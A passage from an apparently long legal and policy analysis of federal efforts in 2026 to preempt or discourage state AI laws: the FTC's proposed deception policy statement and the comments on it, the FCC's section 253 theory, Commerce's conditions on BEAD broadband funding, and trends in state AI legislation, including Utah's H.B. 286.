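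The FTC could instead argue that the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, which lawyers call obstacle preemption. The practical difficulties of disclosure give this argument some support. A general chatbot answers questions about marriages, medicine and tax, and a notice prominent enough to change what users expect from every answer could be a nuisance. A company might also fear that if it announces that it adjusts scores by sex, a rejected man could sue.

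Neither difficulty helps the FTC much. Sayyed argues that a burden of disclosure can't support obstacle preemption, and it would be odd if it could, since companies routinely make disclosures under Section 5. The rejected man would sue under discrimination law. He might prove that the adjustment was illegal, but not that Colorado had required anyone to lie.

The government may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but it has much less room to make them recite contested opinions. It could hardly make a company describe its fairness testing as "ideology". Sayyed answers that the company can satisfy both the state and federal governments just by describing its objectives in its own words.

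The FTC's theory could still apply to a state law that required chatbots to answer some factual question falsely and banned companies from telling users about the requirement. Companies couldn't obey such a law without deceiving customers, so a judge would probably find a conflict, though the FTC hasn't identified any law like this.

### What EPIC told the FTC

EPIC filed its comments on the last day. It argues that under the Constitution only Congress can preempt state AI laws, and it makes two arguments about Section 5.

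The simpler argument is that a reasonable consumer expects companies to follow the law, including state law. People applying for a job or a loan also expect that nobody will discriminate against them. So a company that adjusts its software to comply with an anti-discrimination law is doing what consumers already assume it does, and misleads no one. EPIC adds that a company that ignores such laws is more likely to be deceiving consumers.

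This argument uses the FTC's own test against it rather well, and 21 attorneys general made the same point. Their comments, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), give the example of a hiring tool that rejects qualified older applicants. An employer who paid for a lawful tool would feel cheated to receive one that broke the law. They also mention a February 2026 Justice Department settlement with a company over AI-generated job advertisements that excluded American workers, so federal officials evidently expect some adjustments too.

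The argument is weaker across state lines. If companies build one model for the strictest state, a user in Texas may not know that a chatbot's developer adjusted it for Colorado. This is probably the FTC's best reply to EPIC, but it supports telling the Texas user about the adjustment rather than striking down Colorado's law.

EPIC also argues that biased systems may themselves violate Section 5's separate ban on *unfair* practices. Under the test set by Congress, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. EPIC says that algorithmic discrimination meets all three parts. In its view, losing a home or a job is a serious injury, applicants can't choose the software that screens them, and no benefit is large enough to justify the harm.

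EPIC relies mostly on the FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its stores. The FTC found that the system had caused "substantial injury to consumers, and especially to Black, Asian, Latino, and women consumers". It faulted Rite Aid for failing to test or monitor the accuracy of the matches.

In Rite Aid, the FTC treated a badly tested system as unfair and counted the unequal harm against the company. The case also supports the consumer law center's point, because the system's bias was a result of its inaccuracy. For the same reason, it helps less with the difficult version of the hiring tool, where the less equal model is the more accurate one. EPIC's footnotes include a closer precedent, a 2022 complaint in which the FTC alleged that a car dealer, Passport Automotive, acted unfairly by charging Black and Latino customers more than similar white customers.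 But that complaint was an allegation about prices, not a ruling about software.

The current commissioners are unlikely to accept EPIC's reading. After the July proposal, the FTC released a separate statement on disparate impact, and Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* describes that statement as part of a wider campaign against disparate-impact liability. But EPIC doesn't need to win this point, because a state may ban practices that aren't unfair under federal law.

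EPIC ends by urging the FTC to "rescind" the policy statement, but there was nothing to rescind because the FTC had only proposed it. EFF and its partners asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, and the attorneys general asked it not to adopt a statement, which were the requests the procedure allowed. EPIC also writes that the FTC "has issued" the statement to discourage companies from following state laws. That fairly describes the practical risk, since even a proposal may discourage companies, but it makes the statement sound more settled than it was.

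### The cases EPIC left out

In the preemption section of its comments, EPIC cites letters, news reports and its own earlier work, but no court decisions on preemption. It argues only from the separation of powers. A judge would first ask whether Section 5, which Congress *did* pass, conflicts with what Colorado requires, and EPIC doesn't address that question.

EPIC's broadest claim, that the FTC "does not have the authority to directly preempt state law", is also too strong unless it refers only to policy statements. In the 1980s, the FTC adopted the Credit Practices Rule, which banned certain harsh debt collection methods, including some that state laws allowed. Creditors sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985). According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals,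 the rule survived because the FTC had written it to override state law only where the two directly conflicted. EPIC cites this decision in its comments, but only for the definition of a substantial injury.

Five years later, in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the same appeals court struck down an FTC rule that declared certain state restrictions on optometrists, such as limits on branch offices and trade names, to be unfair practices. Section 5 applies to persons, partnerships and corporations, and the court held that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the act. The FTC therefore could not treat a state's own law as an unfair practice without a clear instruction from Congress.

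Together, the two decisions give EPIC a better argument than the one it made. The FTC can regulate what companies do, and a valid rule may displace a conflicting state law, but the agency can't act against the state itself. The proposed statement stays within that limit in form, because it accuses AI companies of deception, not Colorado. But the debt collectors in 1985 were using methods that state law permitted but did not require, so they could obey the FTC by stopping. Colorado law imposes a duty on companies, and the FTC would have to show that they can't meet it honestly.

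The same distinction limits the FTC's best precedent for its claim that state law is no excuse. In *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), an appeals court held that the FTC could find a violation of Section 5 even if the company's conduct was proper under Illinois law. The company, a catalog retailer, had used Illinois courts to sue customers who lived far away, which Illinois allowed but didn't require.

The FTC relies on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which federal law on natural gas displaced a Michigan statute. ICLE, another commenter, replies that the gas law set up a comprehensive federal scheme and that no court has read Section 5 that way. It considers *California v. ARC America* (1989) a closer match, because the Supreme Court let states provide antitrust remedies that differed from the federal ones, and consumer protection has the same history of state and federal law working side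 by side. ICLE also quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for a plurality of the Court in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) that judges must look for a purpose to preempt in a statute's "text and structure", so an appeal to the general aim of protecting consumers would not be enough.

The attorneys general cite *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, the telephone case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency could not give itself power that Congress had withheld. They also contrast Section 5 with the federal law on cigarette labels, which expressly bars certain state requirements. The contrast shows that Congress knows how to write a preemption clause, but it doesn't rule out implied preemption.

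TechFreedom, which wants Congress to override the states, warned the FTC in a March 2026 letter, before the proposal came out, that "Section 5, by its terms, preempts no state law" (TechFreedom, 2026). It also reminded the FTC that the first Trump administration had told agencies not to use guidance "as a substitute for rulemaking". The FTC can make binding rules on deceptive practices through a procedure that involves advance notice, informal hearings and court review. This procedure is slow, and the FTC would have to gather evidence of what AI companies promise and what users expect. Sayyed thinks this procedure is the lawful way to impose duties on a whole industry.

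A judge would probably not defer much to the FTC's opinion. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave little weight to a federal agency's view that its rules preempted state lawsuits, partly because the agency had not let the states comment first. The FTC did invite comments, as TechFreedom had asked. In TechFreedom's *FTC's AI Policy Statement No Substitute for Rulemaking*, Jung said that inviting comments can earn an agency more respect in court, where judges give weight to careful reasoning. Jung also noted that an appeals court had deferred to the FTC's reading of a statute in 2010. But since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. A careful FTC opinion might persuade them, but the proposal's discussion of preemption is so short that ICLE thinks it could mislead courts and companies.

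### The best defense of the proposal

The FTC's defenders can concede most of the disputed points and still defend a narrower claim, that a state can't order a company to deceive its customers when Congress has banned deception. That claim is correct, and in making it the FTC asserts no power to cancel state laws. Even the critics at Tech Policy Press agree that such a state law would conflict with Section 5 in theory. The phrase "to the extent it conflicts", which the FTC uses about Colorado, leaves the rest of a state's law in force.

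The consumer protection half of the proposal is even stronger. People increasingly ask AI systems about their health, money and legal problems, and they deserve to know if a company has designed the system to serve some other purpose. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a national-security think tank, similarly argues that the integrity of these systems is a consumer protection issue. Sayyed supports this part as well, agreeing that AI isn't exempt from Section 5, that a company's motives are irrelevant and that fine print can't correct a prominent false impression. The attorneys general accept that AI companies should answer for what they tell the public.

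The worry behind the politics is also plausible. If states punish AI companies for unequal results, some companies will change their models without telling customers, because that is easier than explaining the trade-off. State regulators have little reason to stop them, but the FTC does. Warning companies that complying with a state law such as Colorado's is no defense for deception could lead to more honest products.

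But on this reading the proposal would only require companies to tell the truth about how they comply with state laws, so it wouldn't threaten those laws. Sayyed suggests that the FTC delete its preemption analysis and say this instead, and ICLE suspects that this may be what the FTC meant. It wouldn't give Trump the relief from state requirements that he wanted, because companies would still have to obey the states and would have to explain themselves to the FTC as well.

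If Colorado sued a developer whose software discriminated, the developer could argue that federal law preempts the state's claim because it could not have complied without deceiving its customers. The judge would then ask why the developer didn't comply and tell its customers. The FTC's proposal offers the developer no good answer, and its paragraph on disclosure would help Colorado's case.

The FTC did not appear to have made its policy statement final by early December 2026, almost nine months after Trump's deadline. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, a month after comments closed. As of early December, no court had ruled on whether Section 5 preempts a state AI law.

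## Can the FCC set a national rule, or Commerce withhold broadband money?

The FTC can at least cite a statute that covers AI companies, since Section 5 applies to most businesses. The Federal Communications Commission has a harder task, because Congress created it to regulate communication by wire and radio, which companies that train chatbots usually don't provide. The Commerce Department controls about $21 billion in broadband grants that states are waiting for, so it can pressure legislatures without preempting their laws.

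### What the FCC asked

The idea of using the FCC is older than Trump's order. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan asked the agency to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. In September, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told a cable industry conference that the agency might be able to block "heavy handed" state laws. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reports that experts doubted it could.

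On September 30, the FCC opened two "Build America" proceedings on state and local rules that make networks harder to build. The wired-network proceeding, the FCC's *Build America* (2025), is a notice of inquiry, which only gathers information. In paragraph 53, the FCC asks whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wired telecommunications service. The wireless proceeding is a notice of proposed rulemaking, the formal step before a binding rule. In it, the FCC asks commenters to "provide legal theories" on how the Communications Act lets it preempt such laws, according to the law firm HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). That request suggests that the FCC had no theory it was ready to defend, although agencies often invite comment on their own authority.

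### The companies the FCC regulates

Both proceedings rely on section 253 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 253), which Congress added in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. States and cities may not "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company's telecommunications service, such as telephone service, and the section expressly requires the FCC to preempt laws that do.

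The difficulty is that the act defines "telecommunications" as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". A phone call fits this definition, but a chatbot doesn't, because it takes in a question and sends back different content. In Arizona and other states' *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), 23 attorneys general argue that AI is a classic "information service", the act's term for a service that generates, stores or processes information by means of telecommunications. Bullock reads the precedents differently and thinks AI systems fall into neither category.

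The attorneys general cite *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) to argue that their label settles the matter. In 2018, the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It also barred states from adopting their own rules. To justify the repeal, the FCC classified broadband as an information service, which put it outside the agency's strongest powers. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. The court held that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt".

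The administration wants one light national standard, but if the FCC has no authority over AI companies, it can't preempt state laws by choosing not to regulate those companies.

Not all the precedents favor the states. A year before *Mozilla*, the federal appeals court in St. Louis held that Minnesota could not regulate a cable company's internet phone service, because state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of not regulating such services. Read broadly, that decision would mean the attorneys general hurt their own case by using the "information service" label. But the decision concerned a service that carried phone calls. Few judges seem likely to extend it to everything that processes information online, since that would also threaten state regulation of banking apps and online shops.

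EPIC made the jurisdictional argument in both proceedings. It filed with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Free Press in the wired proceeding on December 18, 2025, and alone in the wireless one on January 15, 2026. According to EPIC's summary of the December filing, the groups also argued that overriding the states would be ill-advised and unpopular, citing the amount of state activity and the resistance to preemption in Congress. Those points are relevant to whether the FCC should preempt state laws, but have little bearing on whether it has the power to do so. EPIC also calls the notice of inquiry a "proposal to preempt" state rules, although the FCC had so far only asked a question.

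The attorneys general complain that the FCC never defined AI, which they describe as a form of software, and that its question therefore covers half the economy. If the agency could preempt any state oversight of anything that uses AI, they write, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations. The words "uses of AI" are broad enough to include that, though nobody at the FCC had suggested it. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) counts two Republicans among the 23 attorneys general. Tennessee, whose attorney general is one of the two, signed again when 19 states filed California and other states' *Reply Comments of the States* (2026) in the wireless proceeding.

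Opposition from people who want state AI laws gone is more damaging to the FCC. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, call preemption of intrusive state laws "necessary" but say it has to come from Congress. They argue that the FCC has no more authority over an AI system because it uses a data network than the Department of Transportation has over farming because trucks carry produce. They point out that the FCC has long declined to regulate Netflix and other companies that send content over the internet, even when it was regulating internet providers heavily. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, another supporter of preemption, who called the attempt to stretch the Communications Act this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

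### The best argument for jurisdiction

The FCC has a better argument than the claim that AI is a communications service. Section 253 applies to state laws based on their effect, whatever their subject. The FCC doesn't regulate city streets, yet it can preempt a city's rules on digging them up if those rules keep a phone company out. By the same reasoning, it could preempt an AI law that stopped a carrier from offering phone service, even without any authority over AI. *Mozilla* doesn't fully answer this argument, because the FCC would be using a power that Congress expressly gave it.

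Phone companies do use AI. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade group for competitive carriers, urged the FCC to use section 253. The attorneys general quote its list of AI tools that state laws might affect, which includes fraud detection, call routing and customer service. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce mentioned network management and repair. Suppose a state required a human to review every automated decision that denies someone a service, and a court applied this to spam filters that block millions of calls a day. No carrier could review that many decisions, so it would have to turn the filter off, and it might persuade the FCC that it could no longer compete.

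But this argument works for only one law at a time, and it requires evidence. Since the 1990s, the FCC has considered whether a law "materially" inhibits a company's ability to compete. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 2008 that a mere possibility of prohibition isn't enough. The attorneys general say nobody in the proceeding had tried to show such an effect. INCOMPAS's list also includes "workforce management", but requiring a carrier to tell job applicants about its hiring software doesn't stop it from connecting calls. Section 253 also protects state rules that safeguard consumers, as long as they are necessary and treat competitors alike.

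In paragraph 56 of the inquiry, the FCC suggested that nothing in section 253 prevents it from declaring a whole "category" of state laws invalid, rather than reviewing them one by one. That might work for permit fees, which affect networks in much the same way everywhere. But state AI laws cover subjects from deepfake crimes to rent-setting software, so the category would consist almost entirely of laws with no effect on telephone service. California's S.B. 53, for example, has no obvious effect on it.

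### A disclosure standard for AI models

Trump's order also told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, presumably including S.B. 53. Section 253 doesn't help with this, because it lets the FCC remove a state's rule, while a disclosure standard would impose duties on AI developers, which requires authority over them.

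The FCC sometimes claims "ancillary" authority, the power to regulate something Congress didn't mention when doing so helps it carry out a duty Congress gave it. Dunstan and colleagues cite the case that best shows the limit of this authority. The FCC had ordered makers of television equipment to build in technology to prevent people from copying certain digital broadcasts. In 2005, the appeals court in Washington struck down the order, warning that the rules appeared to be "ancillary to nothing". The FCC could regulate the broadcast, but not what a device did with a program after receiving it. A rule about how a developer tests its model has even less to do with transmission. Dunstan and colleagues allow a possible exception for AI systems that could directly damage communications networks, and a disclosure rule limited to those systems might survive.

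Bullock notes that the Biden administration, through an office of the Commerce Department, tried to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of advanced models. Bullock knows of no comparable power at the FCC, and suggests that the agency might draft a standard for Congress to enact. The FCC wouldn't need its own regulatory authority for that, but the standard would preempt nothing until Congress enacted it.

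When asked whether Congress or the agencies had the power to preempt state laws, Carr said the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. By early December 2026, the FCC did not appear to have opened it. The agency's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes its list of onerous state laws.

The Build America inquiry led to a proposal on wired networks, which all three commissioners approved in June 2026. It would presume that a city has violated section 253 if it takes more than 120 days over a permit, and would limit the fees the city can charge. The summary that the FCC (2026) published in the Federal Register doesn't mention AI. Reply comments were due by November 5. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast listed an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws.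 It didn't list an FCC rule.

### The list of onerous laws

The order gave Commerce until March 11, 2026, to publish its list. The LawAI commentary on the signed order assumed that Colorado's AI Act would be on it. S&P Global reported that Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy sent a letter proposing to add New York's RAISE Act, which sets transparency and audit requirements for the most capable models. They argued that the act made New York a "de facto national regulator".

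Five days before the deadline, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, announced a delay. Its head, Arielle Roth, wanted more time to review comments on how states should spend their leftover money. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that the delay also applied to the guidance on which states might be ineligible. In February, NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, had said the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law.

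NTIA kept delaying the guidance. On June 30, Roth told a House subcommittee that it would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On September 3, NTIA issued a notice that covered only one use of the money, a new round of bidding to connect homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) noted that NTIA still had to specify which states would lose access because of their AI laws. On September 4, the agency said that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By early December, nine months after the deadline, Commerce appeared to have published neither the list nor the notice that was to bar states from the funds.

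It isn't clear why. Commerce may have struggled to define "onerous", or its lawyers may have had doubts. In May, Colorado also replaced the law that was the most obvious candidate for the list. The administration does benefit from waiting, because a state can't easily sue over a list that doesn't exist, while legislators still have to wonder whether their bills would be on it.

### Where the $21 billion came from

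Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to connect places without fast internet. In June 2025, NTIA rewrote the program. It dropped a preference for fiber-optic cable, let satellite and fixed wireless companies compete on equal terms, and withdrew approval for non-construction spending, such as digital literacy classes. States had to rerun their bidding, and because the new plans were cheaper, about $21 billion was left over.

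*The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) explains how the statute distributes the money. McGrail advised the deputy commerce secretary under President Biden and now works for an AI safety advocacy group. Congress divided the money among the states by formula, mostly according to how many of their homes and businesses lacked service. NTIA must approve each state's spending plan. If a state doesn't use its share, NTIA "shall reallocate" the money to the other states under the same formula.

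The administration's argument rests on the approval step, in which NTIA must find that a state's proposed use of the money is in "the public interest" and serves the purposes of the act. The last permitted use is a catch-all that covers anything NTIA considers necessary to further the program's goals. The administration argues that AI services need fast networks, so a state that burdens AI reduces demand for the networks that BEAD pays for.

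McGrail reads the approval test as applying to the use of the funds. NTIA can reject a plan that costs too much or connects nobody, but not a sound plan from a state whose other laws it dislikes, since that would let the agency override a formula that Congress fixed. The administration's theory also has no obvious limit. Cryptocurrency needs fast networks too, so NTIA could withhold money from states that regulate it strictly. Most of the listed uses are about connecting people, which makes it hard to read the catch-all as covering a state's rules on chatbots.

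This seems right to me as a reading of the statute, though a court might never get to it.

The statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people generally use to challenge arbitrary agency action. It requires any challenge to be brought in the federal trial court in Washington, and requires the judge to uphold the decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that a decision outside NTIA's powers isn't a decision under the statute, but McGrail notes that the Supreme Court recently described this kind of challenge as narrow. Courts are more likely to hear a constitutional claim, because judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred such claims.

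### Conditions on federal money

Congress can use grants to get states to do things it could not easily order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. *Dole* and the cases around it set five requirements. McGrail's assessment of how an AI condition on BEAD money would do against them comes to roughly this:

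| Requirement | AI condition on BEAD money |
|---|---|
| Serves the general welfare | Probably passes, since courts defer on this |
| Gives states clear notice | Doubtful, because the statute never mentions AI |
| Relates to the purpose of the program | Arguable, because AI services use fast networks |
| Doesn't violate another part of the Constitution | Probably passes, depending on the wording |
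| Doesn't coerce the states | Probably passes, because the sums are too small |

The notice requirement comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). The statute in that case gave states money for services to people with developmental disabilities and listed those people's rights. The Court held that the list did not oblige states to pay for better treatment. A grant is like a contract, and a state can't knowingly accept terms that Congress hasn't stated "unambiguously". When states joined BEAD in 2021, its statute contained no term about AI. Commerce could argue that its notice would warn states before they took the leftover money, but that warning helps only if Congress let Commerce add the term.

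States would probably lose if they argued that withholding broadband money is coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the program. That threat put more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget at risk. West Virginia is among the states most exposed on BEAD, but its leftover share is a one-time payment of about $570 million, or about 2.8 percent of one year's budget. Bullock thought the coercion argument at least plausible, but it looks weak on McGrail's figures.

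All three cases were about conditions that Congress had written, or was said to have written, but here the executive branch would be adding its own. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled on a condition of that kind in November 2025, after the Transportation Department had told grant recipients to cooperate with immigration enforcement. Bullock reports that the judge found the condition unlawful on three grounds: the grant statutes didn't authorize it, it was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, and it violated the constitutional limits on federal spending. States with AI laws could argue the first and third grounds. The second is probably unavailable to them because BEAD is exempt from that act, and a higher court may still disagree with the Rhode Island ruling.

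### Does the failed Senate bill prove Butler right?

Butler reached the same conclusion by a shortcut, inferring it from Senator Cruz's attempt to restrict the broadband money by statute.

The history of the bill offers another explanation for the link to BEAD. Cruz's proposal was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws would have had trouble qualifying, but tying it to grants gave it an effect on the budget. *The AI moratorium* (Bullock, 2025) describes a further change to the text, apparently made at the request of the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on those rules. The sponsors would therefore have needed the link to BEAD even if they had been certain that Commerce could withhold the money on its own.

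The timing also weakens the inference that the sponsors thought Commerce had no power over the leftover money. NTIA restructured BEAD in June 2025, the same month the Senate was rewriting the moratorium, so the sponsors weren't considering a settled pool of money.

The bill supports Butler better as a comparison. Its final drafts put the AI condition in the statute and applied it only to states that took new money, so a state could have avoided the condition by turning the money down. That comes much closer to what *Pennhurst* requires. Trump's order would attach a similar condition to money that Congress had already divided among the states, under a 2021 statute that does not mention AI. Butler is probably right that Commerce lacks the power, but the reason is the text of that statute, and the failed bill adds little to the argument.

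### What states have lost so far

No state appears to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law. Without a list, NTIA has no official basis for singling out a state. But every state with leftover money has had to wait for most of it, including states that regulate AI lightly. In June, Members of Congress (2026) complained to Commerce that by mid-May they had received no reply to their August 2025 letter asking how states could use the money. The August letter came months before Trump's order, so the AI condition can't be the only cause of the delay.

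Threats have had more effect than the formal process. In May 2026, Louisiana legislators halted several AI bills after the White House threatened the state's BEAD funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). The same article describes a California case unrelated to AI. In June 2025, Assemblymember Tasha Boerner withdrew a bill that would have required internet providers to offer a $15 plan, saying that NTIA's new rules had "put at risk $1.86 billion" for the state.

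California has since tried a different response, accepting the money while defending its own rules. NTIA offered the state about $1.4 billion on terms that would stop it from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). Advocacy groups urged the state to refuse. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state took the money in early November and said it still stood behind its net neutrality law. The state also wanted to keep its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require a phone company to serve anyone in its area who asks. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state's letter had not changed NTIA's position.

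California could keep a net neutrality law partly because the FCC lost *Mozilla*. NTIA is now trying to do through a grant agreement what the FCC failed to do by rule. A judge would find net neutrality easier than AI to connect to BEAD's purpose, because net neutrality rules govern the companies that BEAD pays to build networks. So if NTIA can't enforce its terms against California's internet rules, it would have little chance of enforcing similar terms against an AI law. If it can, the AI condition would still have to overcome the objection that the statute doesn't mention AI.

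California accepted both the BEAD money and the legal risk, which complicates a common prediction about which states would give in. Bullock quotes two conservative writers, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued that small rural states need the funds while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". Taking the money despite the risk may be easier for California, which has a large legal staff, than for Louisiana.

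A larger sum could eventually be at stake, because Section 5(b) of the order tells every federal agency to consider attaching AI conditions to its discretionary grants. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, Bullock writes, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary. The leaked draft described a binding agreement in which a state would promise not to enforce its AI law in any year it took the money. Each grant program has its own statute, so a condition that fails for broadband might survive in another program. States would have to challenge the conditions one program at a time, and some may prefer not to. When Trump signed the order, Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, suggested to Fierce Network that states might not fight the BEAD condition so they could get their money sooner.

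## Have states held back anyway?

States enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, compared with 121 in the first half of 2025. The counts come from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University. So the federal campaign did not stop state lawmaking. It may still have killed particular bills, as the threat to Louisiana's broadband money seems to have done in that state, and EPIC's legal argument can't protect a bill that never becomes law.

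### Bills and laws in 2026

Six months after Trump signed the order, the Associated Press surveyed what states had done since. Its article, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found that the order didn't seem to have discouraged them. Legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the year before. The first row below gives EPIC's figures, and the rest are Babwah Brennen's:

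| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | Over 1,200 in the full year | Around 1,400 by July |
| AI laws enacted by July 1 | 121 | 109 |
| States with a new AI law by July 1 | 39 | 29 |
| Data center laws enacted by July 1 | 27 | 28 |

The number of bills was growing faster before the order. In *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counts 634 AI bills and 99 enacted laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Comparable totals for vetoes are harder to find. Babwah Brennen mentions one veto in 2026, of a moratorium on data centers in Maine, but it is poor evidence of federal pressure because Trump's order told his advisers to leave data centers to the states.

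The legislative calendar explains part of the fall from 39 states to 29, which looks like the best sign that the threats worked. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so they could account for up to four of the ten missing states. They may also account for the small drop in the number of laws. CCIA's count for 2025 included 32 laws from Texas, Utah and North Dakota, and only Utah had a regular session in 2026.

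Babwah Brennen also checked whether the states that passed nothing had more broadband money at stake. As of July 1, those states had an average of $921 million in BEAD funding, against $742 million for the states with new AI laws, as would be expected if the threat had worked. But California, with $1.86 billion, was still in session and likely to pass something. Moving it to the other group lowers the first average to about $874 million and raises the second to about $780 million (the article prints these two figures the wrong way round). The remaining gap means very little, because Texas has the largest BEAD allocation of any state and had no regular session. Party doesn't explain much either, since 61 percent of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

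### Safer subjects

The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. In 2025, only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. In 2026, fourteen states, eight of them under Republican control, passed such laws or similar ones. At least six new laws restrict health insurers' use of AI, in states as different as Iowa and Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska restricted the use of AI to vary prices. Maine banned therapy chatbots, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. A year earlier, the state had only required companies to tell consumers they were talking to AI.

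Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination suffered what Babwah Brennen calls a "near total collapse", with Colorado's rewrite as the main example. Rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, advanced slowly and only in Democratic states. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at those companies but didn't require the companies to assess risks or report incidents. Illinois legislators went further and passed a bill that requires a yearly outside audit, with nearly unanimous support that included Republicans. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wasn't worried about Trump's threat and described Illinois as "pretty independent".

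This pattern matches the preferences in Trump's order fairly closely. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have steered legislators toward child safety and data centers by exempting those topics, though he expects both would have drawn attention anyway.

The shift also began before the order. Gluck, Do and Rice reported in *The State of State AI* (October 2025) that legislators had moved from sweeping frameworks toward narrower laws built on transparency. Governors had already vetoed or derailed some of the broad bills as too hard on the industry. Teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots had also given legislators of both parties a reason to regulate chatbots. At most, the order reinforced a choice many states were already making.

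### The Utah bill

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who later joined Butler on the December panel, introduced H.B. 286 in January 2026. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put its main duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If they ran a large chatbot that minors were likely to use, they would also have needed a child protection plan. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and employees who reported dangers could have sued over retaliation, according to a summary by the Better Utah Institute.

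A Utah House committee backed the bill 8 to 0 on January 27, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that White House officials had spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him to drop the bill. According to one source, they offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

The White House's written objection, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is a one-sentence memo dated February 12. The administration declares itself "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo doesn't cite any federal law, threaten a lawsuit or mention broadband grants.

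The Utah House set the bill aside on February 5, a week before the memo, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill never reached the Senate. It ended on March 6 in the House's file of bills not passed, as BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows. Two press accounts conflict with this record. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, and Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, set it aside a few days after the memo.

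So the memo can't have caused the House to stop. The phone calls might have, because they began around the start of February. House Speaker Mike Schultz later said he could "understand some of the concerns" the administration had about a state legislating on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also said the White House had raised national security, but he didn't explain when KUER asked him to (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). Utah's Republican leaders also had their own objection to regulating how companies develop AI, which was that the companies might leave for countries with laxer laws.

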